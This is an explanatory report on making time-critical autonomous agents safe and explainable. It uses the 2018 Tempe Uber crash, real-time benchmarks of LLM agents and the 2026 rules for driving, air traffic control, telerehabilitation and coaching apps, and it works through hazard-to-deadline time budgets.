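# Assurance and explanation for autonomous agents that must act on time

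## What it means to act correctly and on time

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. A driverless car is a familiar example, but software that guides a patient through physiotherapy at home or gives instructions to aircraft can also be an agent. Many of these agents work under time limits. Braking for a pedestrian, for example, helps only while there is enough road left to brake on. Showing that such an agent is fit for use draws on real-time computing, which provides guarantees about timing, and explainable artificial intelligence, which provides methods for showing people why a system did what it did. The two fields developed largely separately.

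### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Over the next four seconds, the software labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object, a vehicle again and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. The designers had not allowed for people crossing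 away from a crosswalk.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software placed the woman fully in the car's path and recognised an emergency. It then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software was meant to use the second to verify the hazard and calculate another path, unless the operator took over first, but it did not alert her when the pause began. At 0.2 seconds before impact, an alarm sounded and the software started a plan for a gradual slowdown. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

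Warning the operator, slowing down and steering away were all reasonable actions, but they came too late. The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how late. Uber had capped both the force of automatic braking, at 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) needs some 42 metres to stop, and the Tempe car was that far away a little over two seconds before impact. The time budget is the time between a hazard becoming detectable and the last moment when action still works, shared among the steps in between. Counted from the first radar detection, the budget for a full stop was about three and a half seconds, but the software took 4.4 seconds to recognise the emergency. A full stop is a strict standard, since a slower car might have given the woman time to get clear, but the estimate shows that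 the time was spent on classification and prediction, well before any decision about braking.

### Deadlines, and why the average does not help

The value of a late result depends on the task. *Real-time multi-agent systems* (Calvaresi, Dicente Cid and colleagues, 2021) classifies deadlines by what happens when they are missed. A result loses value gradually after a soft deadline and is worthless after a firm one. Missing a hard deadline could also be catastrophic, so it counts as a system failure even if the late result is correct. One agent can have several kinds of deadline. For example, a rehabilitation device may have a hard deadline for stopping a motor before it overstretches a joint and a soft one for drawing a progress chart afterwards.

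The same work distinguishes reasoning about time from reasoning in time. An agent reasons about time when time is part of the problem, as when it draws up a timetable of therapy sessions or predicts that two aircraft will reach the same point at the same minute. It reasons in time when it finishes reasoning before the deadline. The two skills are independent. A planner can, for example, produce an excellent schedule but deliver it after the first item was due to start. Calvaresi and colleagues argue that existing theories and applications of multi-agent systems (groups of agents that exchange messages and cooperate) only reason about time. They attribute much of this failure to the schedulers that decide which task an agent runs next, the software that carries messages and the protocols by which agents negotiate. These all came from general-purpose computing, and none of them guarantees when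 anything will finish.

The gap is easy to measure in agents that run on large language models, because researchers can give the same model the same task with the clock stopped and with the clock running. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with computer games, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. When the game paused for each answer, GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, beat a much faster model called Jev in five of six game types. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. One recorded failure in Snake follows the Tempe pattern. A left turn was safe when the model saw the board, but the response took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667, so by the time the turn took effect, it led into a fatal square.

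In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agents in games under increasing time pressure. They measured time by the amount of text the model generated. After a fixed amount, the game advanced, using a default action if the agent had not chosen one. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 under the least time pressure and 0.05 under the most, largely because it carried out plans for situations that had already passed. Training is part of the problem. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained in games that paused until it acted lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. A model trained with the paper's methods, in games that did not pause, lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on a new one.

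Games differ greatly from traffic, and these agents read text descriptions of the scene, whereas a car has cameras and radar. Still, comparing the paused and live runs isolates the effect of time pressure, since little else changes between them. It also shows that a quick answer is not enough. Of the 13 models that Pan and colleagues ran live, the fastest answered in a quarter of a second and scored 7.42, while the best took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62.

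All of these response times are averages, and an average doesn't show whether a system meets a hard deadline. Suppose a car's planning software runs ten times a second and has a tenth of a second for each run. It finishes in 50 milliseconds 999 times out of 1,000, and once in 1,000 it takes two seconds. The average is about 52 milliseconds, well within the limit. Yet a two-second run will occur about once every 100 seconds, and at 45 mph the car travels 40 metres before that run finishes. Slow runs also tend to come when the scene is crowded and there is more to compute, which may be when a prompt answer matters most.

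Acting on time depends on the worst-case execution time, the longest a piece of software can take to run on given hardware. Engineers either derive it by analysing the program, which gives a very pessimistic figure, or run the program many times and add a margin to the longest time they saw. Calvaresi and colleagues stress that real-time systems need predictability more than speed. A system built only to be as fast as possible can work well for a long time and then, even with no fault in its logic, fail in a rare combination of circumstances because one task finished late.

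### Assurance and explanation under a deadline

Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough to use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system does its intended job safely and reliably within its declared operating domain, the conditions in which it is approved to work. At Tempe, the operating domain was mapped roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in any weather short of heavy rain or snow. Developers usually gather the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A United Nations forum built its June 2026 rules for driverless vehicles around safety cases, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

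A deadline makes assurance harder in two ways. The safety case has to show that the agent will choose acceptable actions and do so soon enough, even in the slowest case. And while the agent is running, every check on an action uses up time that the action needs. Uber's action suppression was such a check, which guarded against the real danger of needless emergency braking in traffic but took up one second of the 1.2 that remained.

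A common remedy is to put the check in a separate, simpler component. A run-time monitor watches the agent while it works and can trigger a fallback, a simpler behaviour that takes over when the agent fails or leaves its operating domain. The fallback tries to reach a safe state, such as a car stopped out of traffic. Volvo had fitted the Tempe car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which might have served as a fallback, but Uber disabled both while its software was driving. NTSB investigators concluded that this had removed a layer of protection. That left only a handover, the transfer of a decision or of control from the agent to a person, with 0.2 seconds' notice.

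Explanation has a longer history in philosophy and psychology than in engineering. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) starts from Josephson and Josephson's definition of an explanation as "an assignment of causal responsibility". Drawing on other writers, it adds that an explanation is a process as well as a product, and that the process resembles a conversation in which the recipient judges whether the answer is good enough. A conversation takes time, and the Tempe alarm left none for even one exchange. From the sound alone, the operator could not know what the software had detected or why it was slowing the car.

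*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) formally distinguishes explanations that come before, during and after the event they explain. An explanation is in time if it arrives while its recipient can still use it. That depends on what the recipient has to do next, so the order of explanation and event does not settle it. If a rehabilitation device stops in the middle of an exercise, the patient can still use the reason several seconds later, as long as it comes before the next repetition. A driver who has to take the wheel needs the reason beforehand. A crash investigator can still use an explanation weeks after the crash.

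The explanation must also be faithful, which means stating what actually determined the agent's action. Time pressure makes this harder too, because a stock phrase is quicker to produce than an account of the particular case. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), a research manifesto about agents in company workflows, still lists when to generate explanations and how long to keep them among its open questions.

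### The 2020 proposal to join the two fields

*In-time Explainability in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Alzetta, Giorgini and colleagues (2020), is an early and explicit statement of the demand that an agent both meet its deadlines and explain itself in time. It names autonomous driving, telerehabilitation, personal coaching and air traffic control as fields where this matters, and argues that each existing kind of system had half of what they need. Real-time systems met their deadlines but could not reason explicitly about their own conduct, and the classical ones could follow only behaviour that their designers had fixed in advance. Explainable agents could give reasons and adapt, but nothing guaranteed that they would decide, or explain, by a given moment. Alzetta and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to provide explanations in time.

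Their example is a deer on the road. A car that brakes or swerves by reflex may meet its deadline but still go into a ravine. They want any swerve to come from reasoning about its consequences, and they want that reasoning to finish in time and be available afterwards as an explanation. They sort systems into five classes, by the setting each suits, to show where their proposal fits.

| Setting | Class of system | What the class offers |
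|---|---|---|
| Not safety-critical | General-purpose software, such as in-car entertainment | Efficient use of computing resources |
| Not safety-critical, but people need reasons | Explainable AI systems | Explanations without guaranteed timing |
| Safety-critical and predictable | Real-time control systems | Guaranteed timing for behaviour fixed in advance |
| Safety-critical and changing | Real-time multi-agent systems | Guaranteed timing with some ability to adapt |
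| Safety-critical, changing, and people need reasons | The proposed real-time explainable agents | Guaranteed timing, adaptation and explanations |

The last class did not yet exist. Alzetta and colleagues proposed to build it on the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent picks plans from explicit beliefs and goals, and they set out a roadmap in four phases:

1. Write deadlines, priorities and worst-case execution times into the agent's goals, plans and actions, so that a real-time scheduler can govern its deliberation as well as its movements.
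2. Decide what the agent does when a plan fails. A failed explanation counts here too, for instance when there was no time to finish the exchange or when the agent misjudged what the listener already knew.
3. Give groups of agents a way to communicate with bounded delays, which the standard message language for agents does not provide.
4. Build a prototype and test it, in simulation and then on real devices.

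The paper proposes a research programme, with no prototype or measurements, and works through scenarios only for telerehabilitation and for autonomous vehicles and robots. Its most useful idea for a builder is probably that explaining is itself a task that takes time. If the time an explanation will take is known in advance, the agent can give a brief reason when time is short and a fuller one otherwise. The paper accepts that its agents will probably use computing resources less efficiently than ordinary software, because a guarantee for the worst case means reserving capacity that usually stands idle.

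### Four sectors with different clocks

Alzetta and colleagues give no time scales for their four fields, though the time scales differ widely. The figures below for rehabilitation, coaching and air traffic control are order-of-magnitude estimates.

A driving agent controls the car itself and can hurt its passengers and anyone else on the road. It has seconds at most to act, and often less when someone steps out from behind a parked van. The technology has moved well beyond test cars with an operator on board. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) puts the number of robotaxis covered by a single US federal investigation at nearly 2,900. The investigation concerns reports that Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses after a software fix.

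Air traffic control allows more time for each decision, with far more lives at stake. Today controllers give instructions and pilots carry them out, with support from software. The EASA concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or team up with them, and leaves "advanced automation" to later guidance. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close 15 nautical miles a minute, so a pair 30 nautical miles apart would meet in two minutes. A controller, or an agent in the controller's place, must decide early enough to get an instruction to the pilots and leave them time to respond.

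Telerehabilitation means therapy at home, with sensors worn on the body and usually no clinician in the room. The agent monitors the patient's movement and gives feedback, and some devices also push or resist the limb. A late or wrong movement can injure a healing joint and undo the benefit of the therapy. A single repetition lasts perhaps a couple of seconds, so a correction must come within a fraction of a second to change the movement under way, though advice about the next repetition can wait a little longer.

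A personal coaching agent advises someone on exercise, diet, sleep or mood, typically through a phone. Almost everything it does has a soft deadline. For example, a training plan that arrives in the evening instead of the morning loses only a little of its value. But a message that reveals an emergency, such as chest pain during a run or suicidal intent, creates a hard deadline. The agent may then have minutes to get a person involved, and the user can come to serious harm if it continues coaching. Nothing in the agent's routine signals when such a deadline begins, so the agent has to recognize it from an ordinary conversation.

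## Finding the rules that apply in each sector

The rules for an agent determine whom its developer has to convince, and with what evidence. Some are laws already in force, while others are proposals or voluntary standards that regulators accept as one way of meeting a law. Most cover safety in far more detail than explanation, and few give a time limit in seconds.

### Driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Their technical requirements match, but the forum needed both because countries check vehicles in different ways. R185 falls under a 1958 agreement. Most members of that agreement require an authority to approve each type of vehicle before sale, and they recognise one another's approvals. GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes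 the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Neither R185 nor GTR 26 binds manufacturers yet. R185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives members six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given the expected wait as about a month. GTR 26 is already on the global register, but it creates no duties for manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, records that 12 members voted for it on 24 June, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, while three abstained. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety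 regulator, a member can adopt all or part of the text, and one that finds it cannot do so explains why in writing.

Until then, developers work under national and regional rules. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which according to GlobalAutoRegs will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types a year later. The United States still relies on voluntary guidance for the behaviour of driving software. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces a chapter-by-chapter replacement for the last version, from 2017.

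The main UN requirement is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). To show this, the manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and build a safety case. Once the vehicles are in use, it must monitor them and report serious occurrences, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

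GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. A developer therefore has to choose most of the limits that the car must meet, rather than look them up, and persuade an assessor that they are good enough.

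The requirements for behaviour on the road cover three kinds of situation. In nominal situations, or ordinary driving, the car must obey traffic rules, cause no collisions and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. Critical situations include collisions and the danger leading up to them. After a crash, for example, the car must stay where it is unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directs it to move. In failure situations, something has reduced the system's ability to drive. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that includes among these warnings from other vehicle systems, faults that a driver would notice without a warning, and faults in the driving system itself.

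A computer that has become too slow seems to fall into the last group. The draft guidance on reporting supports this reading because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, it includes a loss of computing capability among the system failures that manufacturers report.

The rules also partly cover the deer in Alzetta and colleagues' example. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the negotiators postponed a decision but noted that an annex already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists.

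### Where the driving rules give numbers

One of the few numbers is a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it appears in an annex table of GTR 26 that also covers fallback to a mitigated risk condition, the UN term for a safe state. A car braking at this rate from 20 metres per second needs five seconds and 50 metres to stop, so a fallback this gentle has to start early.

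The rules on handing control back to the driver are partly open to interpretation. The older UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, gives a driver ten seconds to respond before the car normally begins to stop by itself. R185 refers more loosely to the time available for the transition. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted change requests, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They point out that the text does not clearly define when a handover begins if the system initiates it. The length of a handover cannot be measured without an agreed starting point.

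The same group wants a car to go to a safe state when too little time remains for a handover. It proposes a visual warning together with a sound or vibration, which would grow stronger if the person had not responded within "an expected time". If the handover failed, the car would have to tell the person promptly that it had ended and why, which would amount to a small duty to explain in time. The working group that will consider these requests has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

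Guidance on how to read the rules should arrive sooner. The forum was due to consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs notes that the guidance will add no requirements and that manufacturers need not follow its examples. The draft mostly leaves manufacturers to decide the points that matter most for timing.

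Under the draft that GlobalAutoRegs describes, each manufacturer explains how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver. It may compare the car with a model of a reference driver or assess the car's behaviour in other ways, and the draft favours no method. The choice can change the result considerably. At 20 metres per second, a reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds starts braking 15 metres earlier than one who needs 1.5 seconds.

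The rules also require "sufficient" tests of how people respond when the system needs them to take over. The guidance interprets "sufficient" as referring to the scope of the tests, and encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they chose and how many. The drafters removed an earlier reference to statistical methods for judging the sample size. The text also does not prescribe how a car reaches a safe state. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible end states that include a stop in the lane, a stop on the shoulder and a drive to the nearest parking spot. A stop in the lane takes seconds, but a damaged system may have to keep driving for minutes to reach a parking spot.

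The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry body, supported GTR 26 but criticised its vagueness. It argued that nobody can yet measure a car against a competent and careful driver, and that a flat ban on causing collisions ignores stopping distances and reaction times. The first complaint seems fair, because two manufacturers could both claim to comply while assuming different reaction times. The draft guidance softens the ban. If a car has a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, where the driving system contributed, show before approval that it has dealt with the problem. The UK has also found that some requirements in R185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

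The UN rules contain less on human oversight, partly because some of these cars will have no one on board who can drive. Remote staff may help, but in October 2026 the UK was still proposing work on what a car should do when expected remote support does not come.

Explanation mostly means explaining a crash afterwards. Even that may be difficult for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision. Japan has warned that these systems' decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, which makes a root cause harder to find. It has proposed discussing whether these systems need their own requirements.

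### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a general law that affects all four sectors, though unequally. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. Providers must make such a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output, and must supply instructions that state its limits. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it in a safe state. The system must be accurate, secure and robust against errors and faults, and the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this robustness.

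These duties set no general limit on response time. For example, the Act requires a means of stopping the system, but the provider must use its own risk assessment to determine whether a two-second stop is fast enough.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 (previously August 2026) to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 (previously August 2027) to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One lighter duty has applied since 2 August 2026, under which providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

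The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to a rehabilitation device if the AI is a safety component or is itself the device, and if medical device law requires an outside body to assess the device. The duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft equipment, but the EU has to take them into account when it writes rules for those sectors. A coaching agent usually only has to disclose that it is AI, unless it is a medical device or does something on the high-risk list, such as recognising emotions from a user's face or voice. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but this right covers only uses on the high-risk list and would rarely help a patient or a passenger.

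### Air traffic control

Aviation shows how the EU turns these general duties into sector rules. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as a response to the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems and as a framework that could later extend to other parts of aviation.

How much evidence a developer must supply depends on the possible harm and on how much authority the AI has. EASA distinguishes four levels:

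| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to take in information or make a decision |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

An agent that sent instructions to pilots without a controller approving each one would be at Level 2 or above. Most current proposals for air traffic control are at Level 1, where the AI advises and the controller decides. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems, or Level 3 systems that people can override, before 2035. He gives 2050 for Level 3 systems that people cannot override. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving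 AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work at the technology's current maturity.

Under the proposal, a developer would have to define the operating domain and show that its training and test data represent it. Organisations would also have to set measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations once the system was in use. EASA would at first limit how critical a function AI could perform, and would not allow a system to keep learning in service. Any update would go through a controlled change process. The ban on learning in service also helps with timing, because response times measured before approval still apply to the unchanged model afterwards.

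EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it wants authorities to ask whether the human's role is realistic when something goes wrong. It also suggests that AI tools may not need qualification, a formal check that a tool is fit for use, if someone fully and independently verifies their output. But an air traffic controller with two minutes to separate two aircraft may not have time to check the agent's work properly, and a glance at the answer is hardly an independent check. Explanations have to suit the operational context, and EASA's concept paper includes an objective on their timing.

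None of this is binding yet. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. When it described its recent work to Asia-Pacific regulators in September, it listed the first proposal and a June revision of its concept paper, but no second proposal. EU Regulation 2017/373 already requires air traffic service providers to assess the safety of any change to their people, procedures or equipment before they introduce it, and this would include adding an AI agent.

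The UK kept this regulation when it left the EU, so its Civil Aviation Authority can require the same kind of assessment. The authority's AI strategy adds principles, including transparency and explainability, but no new legal duties. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration both runs and oversees air traffic control. Its safety management rules require a risk analysis for changes that could affect the safety of the airspace, whether or not they involve AI. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats systems that have finished learning separately from those that continue to learn, but imposes no requirements.

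Most of the firm numerical limits in air traffic control are distances, which the developer has to convert into deadlines. Controllers using radar typically keep aircraft five nautical miles apart en route, or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

### Rehabilitation

A device that treats an injury or disability is generally a medical device, so medical device law already applies to it. In the EU, manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and an outside body must assess all but the lowest-risk products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also classifies devices by risk. For example, it puts powered exoskeletons in its middle risk class, with special requirements for testing and training.

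Software can be a medical device on its own. A program that uses body-worn sensors to decide how a patient should exercise after surgery may qualify even though it doesn't move anything. If a device both measures the patient and adjusts the treatment by itself, the developer should check its EU classification early. One rule puts a treatment device in the highest class if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient, as in closed-loop systems. Whether this rule covers a particular rehabilitation robot depends on what its sensors and software do.

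IEC 80601-2-78 is the most specific standard for robots that physically move or support a patient. It covers medical robots for rehabilitation, assessment, compensation and alleviation that have a powered part in contact with the patient, so it doesn't cover sensor-only programs. It builds on IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. Both standards are voluntary, but manufacturers usually follow them to show that a device meets the law, and manufacturers that depart from them need other evidence.

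Under the two standards, if a device relies on an emergency stop, the operator must be able to reach it, and the manufacturer must consider whether a person could react quickly enough for it to prevent harm. The distance a part travels after the stop command must not create an unacceptable risk, and the stop itself must not create a new hazard. If an exoskeleton is holding up a patient who cannot stand, cutting power to its motors could make the patient fall, so its safe state may be to hold its position or lower the patient slowly.

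The device must also keep its force, speed and range of movement within limits that are safe for the patient. These limits vary between patients, since a movement that is harmless for a healthy knee may damage one that a surgeon has just repaired. Manufacturers set the limits through risk analysis, and the clinician may have to adjust them for each patient.

The related alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, sets an alarm's priority by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could develop. Harm with an "immediate" onset can develop before a person would usually have time to correct the problem, so an alarm alone is a poor safeguard and the device has to act by itself. "Prompt" onset usually leaves time for manual action, and "delayed" onset leaves longer. The manufacturer still has to decide which category each hazard belongs in.

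These standards largely assume an operator who can watch the device and respond. At home, the operator may be the patient, whose hand could be strapped into the machine. IEC 60601-1-11 covers home use, where people have limited training. The standards address explanation mainly through instructions, displays and usability testing. IEC 80601-2-78 also covers situation awareness, the operator's ability to perceive and understand what the robot is doing and predict what it will do next. Of these requirements, this comes closest to requiring explanation during treatment, but the robot does not have to give a reason for each action.

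US law recognises that time pressure can make an explanation useless. Some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA guidance treats time-critical decisions differently because the clinician may not have time for that review. A telerehabilitation program that sent urgent recommendations to a physiotherapist could therefore need FDA review even if it explained each one clearly.

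### Coaching

Medical device law may not apply to a coaching agent. US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA also has a policy of not enforcing device requirements for low-risk products intended only for general wellness. EU law likewise excludes software for lifestyle and well-being.

The rules for a product depend mainly on its intended use, which regulators judge partly from the developer's claims. Two products with nearly the same software can therefore face very different rules. For example, an app that helps people relax is a wellness product, while one marketed as a treatment for an anxiety disorder is a medical device.

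The FDA has recently moved this line in places. In July 2025, it warned the wearables company Whoop that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device, although Whoop described it as a wellness feature. In January 2026, the FDA revised its wellness guidance. Wearables that estimate blood pressure with non-invasive sensors can now count as wellness products under certain conditions, including that their makers do not intend them for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA also brought advisers together in November 2025 to discuss what evidence and monitoring should be required for mental health devices that use generative AI, including when a user is in crisis.

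A developer who advertises that a coaching agent can detect heart attacks has probably made a medical device. A standing instruction to call emergency services when a user mentions chest pain probably doesn't make the agent a medical device, but then the developer may have no legal duty to show that the agent recognises such a message. The wellness category thus leaves the agent's emergency response unregulated, even though it is the only part of the product with a hard deadline.

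US states have begun to fill this gap for suicide risk. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain and publish a similar protocol. From July 2027, they must also report annually how often they refer users to crisis services. Californians harmed by a violation can sue. Other states have also passed laws, and Illinois bars AI from providing therapy.

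These laws don't clearly cover every coach. New York's definition covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. California's covers systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. A mood coach that checks in every evening could well meet both. A running coach that discusses only pace and distance probably would not, though its users may also mention suicide.

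Neither law states how quickly the referral must appear for a person in danger, so the developer has to choose the deadline. New York does require the operator to remind users at least every three hours of a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a human. The laws require a referral but no human on duty, so the developer also has to decide whether a phone number is enough or a member of staff should step in. They also do not require the agent to explain why it has interrupted the coaching, although a user who doesn't understand the interruption may close the app.

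### The four sectors side by side

| Sector | Main rules and their status in December 2026 | Timing | Human oversight and explanation | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | EU approval rules bind now. R185 can take effect from the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and GTR 26 needs national law. | A few numbers, such as a 4 m/s² deceleration threshold, but no fixed handover time in R185 | Rules for handover to a user; root-cause explanations after collisions | The reference driver's reaction time, the length of the fallback and the number of tests |
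| Air traffic control | Safety assessment of changes binds now. NPA 2025-07 is a proposal. | Separation distances, with no general response time for AI | Human role according to the AI's level of authority; explanations suited to the operation | The latest moment for a safe instruction and the time a controller needs to check it |
| Rehabilitation | Medical device law binds now. IEC 80601-2-78 is voluntary. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply from August 2028. | Alarm priority according to how soon harm could develop | Emergency stop and situation awareness, with no duty to explain each action | Force limits, stopping time and a safe state for each exercise |
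| Coaching | Wellness products mostly escape device law. Chatbot crisis laws bind in New York, California and some other states. | No stated time for a crisis referral | Disclosure that the user is talking to AI; referral to a crisis service | How to recognise an emergency, how fast to respond and when to involve a person |

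## Turning each hazard into a deadline

Since the rules leave most time limits to the developer, the developer has to derive them from the hazards. The procedure is the same for a car and a coaching app:

1. Name the hazard, including who could be hurt and how.
2. Find the earliest moment when the agent's sensors could reveal it.
3. Find the last moment when the planned action would still prevent the harm.
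4. Divide the time in between among sensing, deciding, acting and any step that a person has to take.

Steps 2 and 3 give the time budget, which depends mostly on physics or physiology, and in step 4 the developer chooses how to divide it. Each share has to cover the slowest case, because the agent's steps usually follow one another and a delay in one leaves less time for the rest. If the shares add up to more than the budget, the developer can add a sensor that reveals the hazard sooner, choose a faster action, drop one of the agent's steps, or make the agent behave more cautiously so that it has more time to respond.

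### A pedestrian 30 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps into view 30 metres ahead. The distance a car needs to brake to a stop is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. At 7 metres per second squared, that comes to about 14 metres. The other 16 metres last about 1.2 seconds, and everything except the braking itself has to fit into them. A developer might divide them like this:

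| Step | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next sensor image | 0.1 s |
| Confirming the pedestrian in three more images | 0.3 s |
| Predicting the pedestrian's path and choosing to brake | 0.2 s |
| Sending the command to the brakes | 0.05 s |
| Delay while the braking force builds up | 0.2 s |
| Reserve | 0.3 s |

The table has no row for a human driver because even an attentive one could take most of the 1.2 seconds to touch the pedal.

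The budget falls quickly as speed rises, from 1.9 seconds at 40 km/h to 0.6 seconds at 60 km/h and zero at about 74 km/h. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the budget at 50 km/h is 0.4 seconds. A developer therefore has to calculate the budget for the worst combination of speed, grip and visibility that the operating domain allows.

The same arithmetic can set a speed limit for a slow agent. If the software and brakes together take 1.5 seconds to respond, the car can still stop within 30 metres from 45 km/h. If parked vans hide pedestrians until they are 12 metres away, the car cannot stop in time from 50 km/h, however fast its computer, because braking alone takes 14 metres. With the 0.85 seconds of delays in the table, the car would have to slow to about 30 km/h before passing the vans, even if no one had appeared.

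### When the hazard starts inside the car

When a fault in the vehicle creates the hazard, the fault-tolerant time interval sets the deadline. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines this interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism is activated. Detecting the fault and reacting to it must together take less than this interval.

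Suppose the steering freezes in the straight-ahead position just as a car enters a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 50 km/h. If the car has 0.85 metres to spare on each side of its lane, it crosses the line after 13 metres, or about 0.9 seconds. A run-time monitor that expects a signal from the steering every tenth of a second, and reports a fault after three missing signals, takes 0.3 seconds to detect the failure. The backup steering then has about 0.6 seconds to take over and turn the car. The developer has to design for the bend, even though the same fault might do no harm for many seconds on a long straight road.

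The interval covers only malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. A developer who listed only faults would have missed the hazard at Tempe, where the software worked as designed.

### How the Tempe car spent its time

The NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash accounts for all 5.6 seconds between the first radar detection and the impact:

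| Seconds before impact | What the software was doing | Time used |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Reclassifying the woman, without predicting that she would cross | 4.1 s |
| 1.5 to 1.2 | Planning to steer around her, as an object partly in the car's path | 0.3 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Suppressing any action | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Sounding the alarm and starting a gradual slowdown | 0.2 s |

The reclassification alone had already taken too long for the car to stop in time. The one-second suppression has attracted more attention, perhaps because it is so hard to defend. Removing it would not have let the car stop in time, and a rough calculation suggests that doing so would have helped less than one might expect.

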